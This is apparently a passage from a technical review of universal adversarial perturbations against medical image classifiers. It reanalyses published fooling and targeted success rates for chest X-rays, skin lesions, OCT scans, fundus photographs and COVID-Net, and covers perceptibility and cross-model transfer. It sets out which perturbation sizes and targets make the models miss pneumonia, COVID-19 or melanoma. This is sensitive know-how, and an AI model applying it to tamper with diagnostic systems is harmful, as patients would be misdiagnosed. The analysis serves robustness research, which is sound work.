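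Random controls matter because some models are sensitive to any noise. Hirano and colleagues tested Inception V3 with random patterns that had the same $L_2$ norm as the computed ones. The random patterns had a fooling rate of 14.1% on skin lesions, 2.4% on chest X-rays and 1.0% on OCT scans. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) used a stricter control for their image-specific attacks. They shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which keeps its values and destroys only their arrangement. They measured the damage by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. At the largest size they tried, a one-step attack cut the average AUC on fundus photographs from 0.86 to 0.33. The shuffled version cut it to 0.73, so part of the damage was due to noise.

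### When every image goes to one class

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their patterns sent most ImageNet photographs to a few dominant classes, although nothing in the algorithm asks for this. The medical patterns often do the same, and in the extreme case the fooling rate follows from the clean predictions alone. Let $q_k$ be the share of clean images that the model puts in class $k$. If a pattern sends every image to class $k$, only the images that were already there keep their prediction, so

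$$R_f=1-q_k .$$

The table applies this to the three test sets of the 2021 study. It uses the true labels instead of the clean predictions, which makes little difference for accurate models.

| Test set | Class that receives every image | Share of the test images | Resulting fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | either class | 50% | 50% |
| OCT scans | any of the four classes | 25% | 75% |
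| Skin lesions | ordinary mole | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Skin lesions | melanoma | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Skin lesions | benign keratosis | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Skin lesions | basal cell carcinoma | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Skin lesions | actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Skin lesions | vascular lesion | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Skin lesions | dermatofibroma | 1.3% | 98.7% |

A classifier that collapses to a single class can have a fooling rate from 33% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the class. Three of the measured patterns came close to the rates expected from such a collapse. With an $L_2$ pattern, VGG16 classified most chest X-rays as pneumonia, and the fooling rate was 49.8%. ResNet50 classified most OCT scans as macular edema, for a rate of 71.2%, and VGG16 classified most skin lesions as benign keratosis, for a rate of 87.6%. All three classifiers had collapsed almost completely, so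 the percentages don't show that the skin-lesion classifier was by far the weakest.

For the same reason, a fooling rate of about 50% on balanced chest X-rays can mean that the attack sent most images to one class, not that it half succeeded. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) report that the fooling rate on chest X-rays saturated at about 50% because most images ended up in the pneumonia class. Minagi and colleagues found the same plateau with patterns that sent most X-rays to the normal class.

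If a pattern only pushes images into class $k$, its fooling rate cannot exceed $1-q_k$. A pattern that also moves images out of class $k$ can exceed this limit, as the one that swapped the two chest X-ray classes on Inception V3 did. Comparing the fooling rate with $1-q_k$ is therefore a quick check on the kind of failure when the dataset is balanced. The check is much weaker for the skin lesions, where most values of $1-q_k$ are near 90% or above.

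A difference in class shares between training and test images can also look like overfitting. Against the smaller COVID-Net model, patterns with $\zeta=2\%$ had a fooling rate of 98.5% on training images and 87.4% on test images. The patterns sent nearly every image to the COVID-19 class, which makes up 1.1% of the training images and 13.4% of the test images. Sending every image to that class would give fooling rates of about 98.9% and 86.6%. Hirano and colleagues attribute the higher training rates to having computed the patterns on those images, but the difference in class shares accounts for practically the whole gap.

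### Which mistake the model makes

On balanced data, a pattern that makes a model classify every chest X-ray as normal has the same fooling rate as one that makes it classify every X-ray as pneumonia. The first makes the model miss every case of pneumonia, while the second makes it miss none but raise a false alarm for every healthy child. For skin lesions, a pattern that makes the model classify every lesion as a mole and one that makes it classify every lesion as a dermatofibroma both cause it to miss every melanoma, but the second has a fooling rate three times as high.

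Mopuri and colleagues make this criticism of fooling rates in general, because a confusion between two breeds of dog counts as much as one between a dog and a vehicle. They propose several replacements, including the fooling rate at rank $K$, which is the share of images whose original class is no longer among the $K$ highest-scoring classes. With $K=1$, it is the ordinary fooling rate.

Mopuri and colleagues compared attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 10,000 photographs. DeepFool, an image-specific attack, never pushed the original class below third place, and in almost all cases it only swapped the top two classes. Universal perturbations from the original algorithm pushed the original class much further down. The share of images whose original class fell out of the top $K$, averaged over values of $K$ up to 100, was 0.28 to 0.40 for the universal perturbations, depending on the network,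 and 0.02 for DeepFool. An attack can therefore have a high fooling rate and still leave the original class in second place, which would matter to a doctor who sees a ranked list.

This measure has little use when there are only two to seven classes. Another of their proposals counts a change only if the old and new classes are far enough apart in meaning, judged by a hierarchy of English words. The medical equivalent would be to count only changes that affect treatment, such as melanoma to mole. The medical studies don't report such a rate, but Hirano and colleagues do give confusion matrices, which are more informative than the fooling rate because they show how many images of each true class end up in each predicted class. Another option for graded diseases such as diabetic retinopathy is quadratic kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises an error of several grades more heavily than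 an error of one.

Tasks other than classification may have no classes to count. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked networks that estimate depth. For such tasks, they generalised the fooling rate to a change in the model's output, measured with the task's own performance metric.

### The baseline of the targeted success rate

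Some images are in the target class before they are perturbed, so the baseline for the targeted success rate is above zero. Hirano and colleagues give baselines of about 50% for either class of chest X-ray, 25% for each OCT class, 10% for melanoma and 65% for ordinary moles. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the baseline is negligible, which may be why the problem gets little attention in the general literature.

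The baseline for a class is the $q_k$ above. Targeting a class with a high baseline makes a high success rate easy to reach but a high fooling rate hard to reach.

Hirano and colleagues print the random control next to each success rate but do not combine the two. A simple correction, with all rates in per cent and $b$ as the baseline, is

$$R_s^{\text{corr}}=100\times\frac{R_s-b}{100-b}.$$

The corrected rate divides the net gain of the target class by the share of images that were not already in that class. For the pattern that targets ordinary moles on Inception V3, the success rate is 93.3% and the random control is 65.6%, so the corrected rate is $27.7/34.4$, or about 81%.

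The correction assumes that images already in the target class stay there. To see how much depends on this, let $s$ be the share of them that stay and $m$ the share of the other images that move in, both as fractions. Then

$$R_s=b\,s+(100-b)\,m .$$

Setting $s=1$ and solving for $m$ gives the corrected rate, which is a lower bound on the share of outside images that the pattern moved into the target class. If 5% of the moles left the class, for example, $m$ would be about 90% instead of 81%. The corrected rate is probably close to the true share for most targeted patterns, because they lower the loss for the target class and so should rarely push its own images out.

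Similar raw rates can give different corrected rates. The melanoma pattern on the same network has a success rate of 94.4%, only one point above the mole pattern, but its control is 12.2% and its corrected rate is 94%. Low rates shrink even more. On OCT scans, the pattern aimed at the normal class has a success rate of 32.4% against VGG16, but the control is 25.4% and the corrected rate is 9%, so the attack mostly failed. Koga and Takemoto reported a similar case with a pattern computed from the model's outputs alone and aimed at ordinary moles on Inception V3. Its success rate was no better than that of a random pattern, but because the baseline was about 65%, the raw rate could still be mistaken for a moderate success.

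A high targeted success rate also doesn't mean that many predictions changed. The pattern with a 93.3% targeted success rate changed between 28% and 34% of all predictions, if images already classified as moles kept that label. A non-targeted pattern twice as large changed 92.2% of the same network's predictions.

Either the clean baseline or the random control can serve as $b$. With the clean baseline, the result is the share of images outside the target class that moved into it. With the random control, it is how much the computed pattern adds to the effect of noise of the same size. Hirano and colleagues found the two baselines almost equal in their 2021 study, but the choice matters for the smaller COVID-Net model, where random $L_2$ patterns put 12.1% of the test images in the COVID-19 class at $\zeta=1\%$ and 25.1% at $\zeta=2\%$.

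### Perturbation sizes in grey levels

Hirano and colleagues give perturbation sizes as percentages of an average norm, which are hard to picture. They do not convert these sizes to grey levels, but readers can do so using the norms they report.

For patterns with an $L_\infty$ cap, $\zeta$ is a percentage of each image's brightest pixel value, averaged over the dataset. Values of 2%, 4% and 6% correspond to about 5, 10 and 15 levels out of 255, as shown in the table of attack settings.

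An $L_2$ cap limits the whole pattern and not any single pixel, so the natural figure is the root-mean-square change,

$$\text{RMS change}=\frac{\zeta\,\overline{\|x\|_2}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\overline{\|x\|_2}$ is the average $L_2$ norm of an image and $d$ is the number of pixel values: 268,203 for the colour images of skin lesions and 89,401 for the greyscale X-rays and OCT scans.

| Images | $\zeta$ | Average $L_2$ norm | RMS pixel value of an image | RMS change |
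|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 85,662 | 165 | 6.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 40,738 | 136 | 5.5 |
| OCT scans | 6% | 15,077 | 50 | 3.0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published norms, on the assumption that Hirano and colleagues computed the norms of greyscale images with one value per pixel. If the software first copied each grey value into three colour channels, the changes for X-rays and OCT scans would be smaller by a factor of 1.7.

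The OCT scans have the largest percentage and the smallest RMS change because most of each scan is dark. The choice of norm also matters most for these scans. Under an $L_\infty$ cap, the 6% is relative to the value of the brightest pixel, so every pixel may change by up to 15 levels, five times the RMS change that the $L_2$ cap allows. On chest X-rays, the factor is less than two. Two patterns with the same $\zeta$ can therefore differ a good deal in strength. Because the RMS change is an average, individual pixels in an $L_2$ pattern may also change by much more than the table suggests.

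### "Almost imperceptible"

Hirano and colleagues call their patterns "almost imperceptible". They support this judgement with example images but report no test with radiologists, dermatologists or anyone else. The earlier work on everyday photographs relied on the same kind of evidence. Hirano and Takemoto conceded that their targeted patterns, at sizes of 6% and 8%, were partly visible on whitish images.

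The limited evidence from other viewers suggests caution. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 50 bird photographs to 330 people recruited online and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed. Each of ten birds appeared in a clean version and in four versions with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People nearly always missed the faintest perturbations, but they spotted most of those at 4 levels and over 80% at 8 levels. The $L_\infty$ caps of about 10 levels for skin lesions and chest X-rays and 15 for OCT scans exceed the largest change tested.

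The comparison is loose. Those perturbations were image-specific, and the participants had seen examples, knew what to look for and saw several versions of each bird. A radiologist in a busy clinic sees one version of an X-ray and has no reason to suspect it. But a radiologist also knows what an X-ray normally looks like, and a pattern may be easier to see on smooth grey areas than on feathers and leaves.

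In Bortsova and colleagues' study, the three first authors compared clean and perturbed medical images side by side and found that visibility depends on the kind of image. A change of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels, was already visible, though subtle, on chest X-rays but almost invisible on fundus photographs. The chest X-ray patterns in the 2021 study have an $L_\infty$ cap four times as large, so calling them "almost imperceptible" seems optimistic, although this comparison too relied only on the researchers' own judgement.

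A proper test would use doctors who do not know which images are perturbed, and it could measure either whether they notice the pattern or whether it changes their diagnosis. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) took the second approach with tissue images. A pathologist, blind to the original labels, labelled clean and perturbed versions of 20 tumour images, all of which had fooled the model when perturbed. The study tested whether the pathologist would recognise fewer tumours in the perturbed versions. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* included human readers in its evaluation of a single diagnostic system, but it used fake images from a generative network instead of adding a faint pattern to real ones. It left the effect on radiologists' own diagnoses to future work.

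## Results when the attacker has the model: chest X-rays, skin lesions and OCT scans

Much of the white-box evidence comes from the 2021 study, in which Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned seven architectures on each of three image collections and attacked all 21 classifiers. On clean test images, the seven architectures averaged 87.3% accuracy for skin lesions, 95.8% for OCT scans and 98.4% for chest X-rays. Hirano and colleagues computed each pattern from the target classifier's gradients and training images, which is about as much access as an attacker can have.

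The table gives the fooling rates of the non-targeted patterns on test images, in per cent, with random controls in brackets. The perturbation size ζ is 4% for skin lesions and chest X-rays and 6% for OCT scans.

| Architecture | Chest, $L_2$ | Chest, $L_\infty$ | OCT, $L_2$ | OCT, $L_\infty$ | Skin, $L_2$ | Skin, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 81.7 (2.4) | 79.8 (3.0) | 70.2 (1.0) | 73.9 (3.4) | 92.2 (14.1) | 90.0 (11.8) |
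| VGG16 | 49.8 (2.2) | 50.0 (2.2) | 72.4 (0.2) | 74.9 (1.8) | 87.6 (4.9) | 86.4 (3.5) |
| VGG19 | 49.3 (3.9) | 49.3 (4.4) | 72.8 (0.4) | 74.7 (2.1) | 89.2 (5.2) | 87.0 (3.7) |
| ResNet50 | 72.6 (7.2) | 73.0 (7.4) | 71.2 (1.1) | 74.8 (5.4) | 91.9 (11.6) | 87.9 (10.1) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 78.0 (2.6) | 77.0 (3.3) | 69.6 (1.4) | 74.0 (3.2) | 94.5 (16.7) | 90.3 (15.2) |
| DenseNet 121 | 69.8 (3.9) | 71.7 (4.1) | 68.8 (1.3) | 73.0 (3.6) | 93.8 (12.0) | 82.9 (10.2) |
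| DenseNet 169 | 67.6 (2.8) | 71.3 (3.7) | 50.3 (1.3) | 72.3 (4.0) | 93.8 (11.7) | 84.2 (9.1) |

All 42 patterns had a much larger effect than noise of the same size. The smallest difference, for VGG19 on chest X-rays, was about 45 percentage points.

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80% for both non-targeted and targeted attacks, and the survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* repeats this claim for pneumonia. For non-targeted attacks, the claim is true only of the skin lesions. Only one of the 14 chest X-ray patterns and none of the OCT patterns passed 80%.

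Attack success rates can't be compared across the three kinds of image, because an attack that makes the model assign every image to one class already scores 50% on the X-rays, 75% on the OCT scans and up to 99% on the skin lesions.

### What happened to each kind of image

On the OCT scans, every $L_\infty$ pattern came within three percentage points of the 75% that would result if the model assigned every scan to one class. The confusion matrices for the $L_2$ patterns show that Inception V3 classified most scans as neovascularisation, while ResNet50 classified most as macular edema. Both diseases count as urgent referrals, so the main harm would be needless urgent appointments for people with healthy eyes.

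The exception is DenseNet 169, where the $L_2$ pattern reached only 50.3% and the $L_\infty$ pattern 72.3%. The $L_\infty$ cap is much looser than the $L_2$ cap on these dark scans, which may explain the difference.

On skin lesions, a pattern with a lower fooling rate can be more harmful. VGG16 has the lowest $L_2$ fooling rate, but the pattern made it label most lesions as benign keratoses, so a doctor who relied on it would mistake most melanomas for harmless growths. With the $L_2$ pattern, Inception V3 labeled most lesions as either dermatofibroma, which is benign, or the combined class of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which doctors treat. Some melanomas would therefore still be treated, though under the wrong diagnosis. With the $L_\infty$ pattern, Inception V3 also labeled lesions as basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis.

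On chest X-rays, the two VGG networks failed differently from the other five. Under the $L_2$ cap, VGG16 classified most images as pneumonia, which produces false alarms, while VGG19 classified most images as normal, which produces missed cases. Under the $L_\infty$ cap, both networks classified most images as normal, so both would miss cases.

The swap of the two diagnoses was not peculiar to Inception V3. Four other architectures also exceeded 50% under both caps, and a little arithmetic shows how far each must have gone in both directions. Let $a$ be the share of "normal" predictions that change and $b$ the share of "pneumonia" predictions that change. The clean predictions are split about evenly, so

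$$R_f\approx\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad\text{and since neither share can exceed 1,}\qquad \min(a,b)\ \ge\ 2R_f-1 .$$

For the $L_2$ pattern against Inception V3, the less affected class must have lost at least 63% of its images to the other. The minimum is 56% for Inception ResNet V2, 45% for ResNet50, 40% for DenseNet 121 and 35% for DenseNet 169. (The paper's discussion attributes the swapped diagnoses to the OCT scans, but it calls that dataset binary, so it must mean the X-rays.)

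A swap lowers accuracy more than a collapse, leaving about one diagnosis in five correct instead of one in two. It might also be harder to notice. A classifier that labels every child's X-ray as pneumonia would soon look broken, but one that swaps the labels on a balanced stream of images reports about as many cases as before.

### Sending images to a chosen class

For the targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues chose one serious and one harmless class in each collection. Under the $L_2$ cap, the perturbation size was 2% for skin lesions and chest X-rays and 6% for OCT scans, which in each case is a root-mean-square change of about 3 grey levels out of 255. The table gives their targeted success rates in per cent, with random controls in brackets.

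| Architecture | Chest: normal | Chest: pneumonia | OCT: normal | OCT: neovascularisation | Mole | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 96.1 (52.8) | 93.3 (47.2) | 84.1 (25.7) | 95.9 (24.8) | 93.3 (65.6) | 94.4 (12.2) |
| VGG16 | 95.6 (50.2) | 95.0 (49.8) | 32.4 (25.4) | 97.7 (24.9) | 89.6 (71.7) | 40.4 (8.3) |
| VGG19 | 97.6 (51.7) | 95.2 (48.3) | 41.2 (25.9) | 97.5 (24.9) | 91.6 (72.1) | 64.6 (8.7) |
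| ResNet50 | 95.7 (53.5) | 95.2 (46.5) | 84.9 (25.8) | 98.5 (24.5) | 97.9 (66.5) | 92.4 (11.8) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 98.3 (53.1) | 93.9 (46.9) | 84.5 (25.6) | 96.2 (24.7) | 92.4 (61.0) | 97.3 (16.1) |
| DenseNet 121 | 94.8 (51.9) | 92.0 (48.1) | 41.8 (25.3) | 88.1 (24.7) | 92.1 (65.2) | 90.5 (13.4) |
| DenseNet 169 | 95.7 (52.0) | 93.1 (48.0) | 41.7 (25.0) | 92.7 (24.2) | 92.9 (65.8) | 92.9 (12.2) |

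The targeted attacks on chest X-rays worked on every architecture and in both directions, with success rates of 85% to 96% after correction for the random control. The weakest pattern aimed at "normal" had a success rate of 94.8%, against DenseNet 121, so only 28 of the 540 test images were not classified as normal. Even if all 28 had pneumonia, the classifier missed the other 242 of the 270 pneumonia cases. The targeted patterns are half the size of the non-targeted ones, so the VGG networks are vulnerable despite non-targeted fooling rates of about 50%.

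Perturbations designed to make the classifier label skin lesions as melanoma succeeded more than 90% of the time on five architectures, but only 40.4% of the time on VGG16 and 64.6% on VGG19. About two thirds of the lesions are moles to begin with, which raises the success rates for the mole target and hides some of the difference between architectures. Corrected for the control, those rates are 63% for VGG16, 70% for VGG19 and between 77% and 94% for the rest. The norm also mattered. On Inception V3, an $L_\infty$ pattern with the same ζ aimed at melanoma succeeded only about 75% of the time.

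On OCT scans, patterns aimed at neovascularisation succeeded on all seven networks, but those aimed at "normal" had success rates of only 32% to 42% on the VGG and DenseNet networks. The corrected rates were 9% to 22% on those networks and about 79% on the other three. At this size, an attacker could make any of the seven networks report disease in healthy eyes, but could make only three of them classify most diseased eyes as normal. Hirano and colleagues do not explain why the VGG and DenseNet networks, which have quite different designs, share this resistance.

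### Whether the VGG networks are more robust

Most of Hirano and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that VGG16 and VGG19 are relatively robust, even though they call the advantage limited. They connect this conclusion with earlier evidence that shallower networks resist adversarial attacks better. On OCT scans, VGG16 and VGG19 had the highest $L_2$ fooling rates of the seven networks. On skin lesions under the $L_\infty$ cap, they had higher fooling rates than both DenseNets. They were less sensitive to random noise on skin lesions, with control rates of 3.5% to 5.2% compared with 9.1% to 16.7% for the others, but these rates don't measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

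The remaining weak results were for targeted attacks. A year later, Minagi and colleagues attacked the same Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16 classifiers with somewhat larger patterns and a step size chosen by grid search, and the targeted attacks on VGG16 were no longer weak. The table compares the two studies' success rates for VGG16. Both studies computed these patterns from the medical training images.

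| Target class | 2021: size and cap | 2021: success rate | 2022: size and cap | 2022: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 2%, $L_2$ | 89.6 | 4%, $L_2$ | 98.7 |
| Melanoma | 2%, $L_2$ | 40.4 | 4%, $L_2$ | 97.6 |
| OCT: normal | 6%, $L_2$ | 32.4 | 8%, $L_\infty$ | 98.6 |
| OCT: neovascularisation | 6%, $L_2$ | 97.7 | 8%, $L_\infty$ | 99.9 |
| Chest: normal | 2%, $L_2$ | 95.6 | 4%, $L_2$ | 99.6 |
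| Chest: pneumonia | 2%, $L_2$ | 95.0 | 4%, $L_2$ | 99.8 |

For the melanoma target, the pattern was twice as large, the step shrank from 0.0024 to 0.0005, and the loop made one pass through the images instead of up to 15. Because all three changed at once, the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of tuning. The random control stayed below 9%, so the larger size had little or no effect without the computed structure.

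The OCT comparison is less fair because an $L_\infty$ cap of 8% lets every pixel change by 20 grey levels, nearly seven times the root-mean-square change of 3 grey levels that the 2021 cap allowed. VGG16's resistance to the "normal" target may well have been real at the lower level. Minagi and colleagues did not include VGG19 or the DenseNets, so the low rates for those networks on the same target could be due either to the networks themselves or to an untuned attack.

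Minagi and colleagues also attacked Inception V3 networks that they had trained from random weights. They computed the patterns from the medical images and made them twice as large as in their main experiments. The fooling rates were 92.7% on skin lesions, 74.5% on OCT scans and 45.9% on chest X-rays, compared with 7.3%, 9.9% and 0.4% for the controls. A medical classifier can therefore be vulnerable to someone who has both its weights and its training images even if its training did not start from ImageNet weights. The chest X-ray rate was well below the roughly 80% for the fine-tuned version of the same architecture, even though that network was attacked with a pattern half as large. The network trained from scratch apparently did not swap the diagnoses in the same way.

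### COVID-Net

In the COVID-Net study, published in December 2020, Hirano and colleagues attacked two ready-made models, COVIDNet-CXR Small and Large, which classified 92.6% and 94.4% of the clean test images correctly. They used perturbation sizes of 1% and 2%. The table shows the results on the 231 test images, in per cent, with random controls in brackets.

| Model | Cap | ζ | Non-targeted fooling rate | Target: normal | Target: pneumonia | Target: COVID-19 |
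|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $L_2$ | 1% | 58.0 (0.4) | 78.4 (46.3) | 71.4 (41.6) | 74.0 (12.1) |
| Small | $L_2$ | 2% | 87.4 (16.0) | 97.8 (39.0) | 98.7 (35.9) | 99.1 (25.1) |
| Small | $L_\infty$ | 1% | 64.9 (1.3) | 64.9 (45.9) | 61.9 (41.6) | 84.0 (12.6) |
| Small | $L_\infty$ | 2% | 87.4 (13.4) | 96.1 (39.4) | 98.3 (37.7) | 100 (22.9) |
| Large | $L_2$ | 1% | 81.0 (3.9) | 71.4 (44.2) | 66.2 (39.0) | 95.2 (16.9) |
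| Large | $L_2$ | 2% | 85.7 (22.1) | 98.3 (34.6) | 98.7 (32.9) | 100 (32.5) |
| Large | $L_\infty$ | 1% | 77.1 (3.5) | 56.7 (44.2) | 53.2 (40.3) | 92.2 (15.6) |
| Large | $L_\infty$ | 2% | 85.7 (19.9) | 93.9 (35.9) | 98.3 (33.8) | 100 (30.3) |

At 2%, each model has the same non-targeted rate under both caps, as expected when every image ends up in the COVID-19 class. For the Small model, that rate is 87.4%, or 202 of 231 images, so 29 kept their label. These should be the images that the model already classified as COVID-19 without noise. The faintest $L_\infty$ noise, which changed only three predictions, also left 29 images (12.6%) in that class.

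Only 31 of the test images show COVID-19, so a model that always answers COVID-19 makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 86.6%. The error rate and the fooling rate are nearly equal here, so it is easy to miss that the paper's numbers don't match its definition of the fooling rate.

All 200 mistakes are false alarms, so the attack would fill isolation wards and inflate case counts, as Hirano and colleagues point out, but it would not hide any infected patients. Hiding them takes a targeted pattern. At 2%, the $L_2$ pattern aimed at "normal" left only five test images outside that class on the Small model, so at least 26 of the 31 COVID-19 cases were classified as normal.

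At 1%, that attack mostly failed on the COVID-19 images, which were the ones that mattered. On the Small model, the $L_\infty$ patterns aimed at "normal" and "pneumonia" each moved about half of the other class to the target, but the model still recognised almost all of the COVID-19 images. Hirano and colleagues saw no remarkable difference in success between the target classes, apart from relatively high rates for COVID-19 on the Large model. Correcting for the random control reveals a large difference on the Small model too, with success rates of 82% for COVID-19 and 35% for each of the other two targets.

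Hirano and colleagues also suggest that COVID-Net is more fragile than networks for everyday photographs, which needed a ζ of 5% or more for success rates above 80%. One of their explanations is that chest X-rays look so alike that many lie close to a class boundary. The targeted results on children's X-rays, where a ζ of 2% was enough on all seven architectures, fit this idea. But neither study measured how far the images lie from a boundary. Also, ζ is a percentage of the image norm, which makes it a poor measure for comparing bright X-rays with varied photographs.

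### Why rare classes attract the images

Hirano and colleagues attribute the dominant classes in both studies to class imbalance, since classifying every image as a rare class changes the most predictions. COVID-19 and dermatofibroma each make up 1.1% of their training sets, and actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease together make up 3.3%.

The loop never compares classes, but it probably favours rare ones because only images the pattern hasn't yet fooled contribute steps. If the pattern starts moving skin lesions towards the mole class, thousands of training images in that class contribute steps away from it, compared with only about 76 for dermatofibroma. In a later experiment with patterns made from everyday photographs, Minagi and colleagues also found that images tended to end up in classes the model rarely predicted for clean images.

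Class imbalance doesn't fully explain this, because the OCT collection is perfectly balanced and most scans still ended up in one class. The dominant class can also change with the attack's settings. Minagi and colleagues recomputed the non-targeted pattern with different settings, using the same Inception V3 skin-lesion classifier and the same training images. The dominant classes were then melanoma and benign keratosis, each about ten times as common as dermatofibroma.

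The random controls for COVID-Net point to a different cause. When the random noise increased from 1% to 2% under the $L_2$ cap, the share of test images classified as COVID-19 roughly doubled on both models. Random noise isn't optimised to fool the models, so something in the models themselves must make them default to COVID-19 when an image is disturbed.

Hirano and colleagues suggest that COVID-Net's training may have made its decision for the COVID-19 class oversensitive to small changes, because it gave errors on COVID-19 images extra weight to make up for their small number. The skin-lesion training made a similar correction by showing images from the rare classes more often. Class imbalance may therefore make models more vulnerable through the methods used to correct it. Training the same network with and without the extra weight would show whether this is the case, but neither study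 did this.

### White-box attacks from 2023 onwards

None of the experiments above used fundus photographs, but Mukherjee and colleagues attacked seven networks that grade diabetic retinopathy from them: ConvNeXt-Tiny, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0 and B4, MobileNetV3, RegNet and ResNet18. The fooling rates range from 90.0% to 95.1%, but they are of little use for comparing the networks because the loop ran until the rate passed 90%. They were also measured on the same images used to compute the patterns. The number of passes is slightly more informative. Three networks needed only one, while ResNet18 needed five.

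Agreement with the clinicians' grades on test images is better evidence. It is measured by quadratic kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On clean photographs, the seven networks scored between 0.81 and 0.86. When each network's own pattern was added, MobileNetV3 fell to 0.06, EfficientNet-B0 to 0.13, ConvNeXt-Tiny to 0.21 and DenseNet121 to 0.27. EfficientNet-B4, RegNet and ResNet18 scored between 0.41 and 0.44.

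A network that gives every photograph the same grade has a kappa of zero, so those last three networks did not collapse to a single grade on the test images. Either the patterns worked less well on new photographs or they shifted many predictions by only one grade, which kappa penalises lightly. Confusion matrices would distinguish the two, but Mukherjee and colleagues give none. They also don't report the perturbation size or a random control, so their results show that a universal perturbation can make fundus classifiers fail badly, but not how faint it can be.

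Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) also used the children's chest X-rays in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*. Many diagnostic programs can display a heat map of the regions that influenced a prediction, and an ordinary universal perturbation visibly changes it. Ning and colleagues therefore trained a second network to turn random noise into patterns that fool the classifier without changing the heat map. The loss function has one term for fooling the classifier and another for preserving the heat map. Once the classifier is fooled to a set degree, the first term no longer contributes, and training continues only on the second.

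They tested it on ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which had clean accuracies of 87.8% and 91.5%. The $L_2$ cap of 2,000 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 5 grey levels if the images have three colour channels, close to the size in the 2021 study. The original loop had fooling rates of 75.8% on ResNet18 and 75.2% on DenseNet121. The new patterns reached 79.5% to 84.9% on ResNet18 and 76.1% to 83.8% on DenseNet121, so keeping the heat map steady did not lower the fooling rate.

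The new patterns only partly hide the attack's effect on the heat maps. On DenseNet121, the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.45 with the original loop to 0.54 with the new patterns for one common type of heat map. For another type, it rose from 0.72 to 0.85. Ning and colleagues call the attacked heat maps perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, but that is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.54.

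The paper also leaves unclear what kind of misdiagnosis these patterns cause, because it doesn't report the share of each class in its test set or which classes the model assigned to the perturbed images. In the full collection, 73% of the X-rays show pneumonia. If the test set is similar, a pattern that made the model label every child healthy would change about 73% of the predictions.

These white-box studies, from 2020 to 2024, all attacked convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighbouring pixels. Vision transformers have been replacing these networks, but the evidence on them is indirect. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, attacked three transformers and four convolutional networks with skin, retinal and chest images, including X-rays from the CheXpert collection. White-box attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.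 But the perturbations were image-specific, and the models had ImageNet weights with no medical training, so none was making a diagnosis. It is not yet known how a transformer trained to read chest X-rays, skin lesions or fundus photographs would respond to a universal perturbation.

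## Whether a perturbation made for one model fools another

Hirano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that vulnerability to universal perturbations "depended very little on the model architecture", meaning that they could attack every architecture they tried. They computed a separate pattern for each network from its own gradients. Hirano and colleagues did the same with the two COVID-Net models, and Ning and colleagues with ResNet18 and DenseNet121. These attacks don't show that a single pattern fools several architectures. An attacker without the target's weights needs a pattern that works across models, because they must compute it on a substitute.

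To measure transfer, researchers compute a perturbation on a source model, add it to test images and record how a different target model classifies them. With several models, the results form a square table with one row per source and one column per target. The diagonal contains the white-box results, and the other cells contain the transfer results.

### The ImageNet table

The expectation that universal perturbations transfer comes from the original experiments on everyday photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six patterns on all six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

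| Pattern made on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | **77.8** | 73.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | **78.3** | 55.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | **93.3** | 74.0 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | **93.7** | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 | **84.0** | 50.5 |
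| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 45.5 | **78.9** |

The average fooling rate is 84% on the network a pattern was made for and 52% on other networks, so the patterns kept roughly six tenths of their effect. That is substantial, but the abstract's statement that they "generalize very well across neural networks" is generous. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also say that a pattern made on VGG-19 is likely to fool an unknown network, but its lowest rate, on GoogLeNet, was 53.6%, slightly better than even.

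The four highest transfer rates, from 71.8% to 74.0%, are all between similar networks, either VGG-16 and VGG-19 or the eight-layer VGG-F and CaffeNet. Excluding them lowers the average to 49%. Transfer also varied with the source network. Patterns made on the two deep VGG networks fooled other networks on about 62% of images, compared with 43% for the pattern made on GoogLeNet. All six networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the table does not show how well patterns transfer from substitutes trained on different data.

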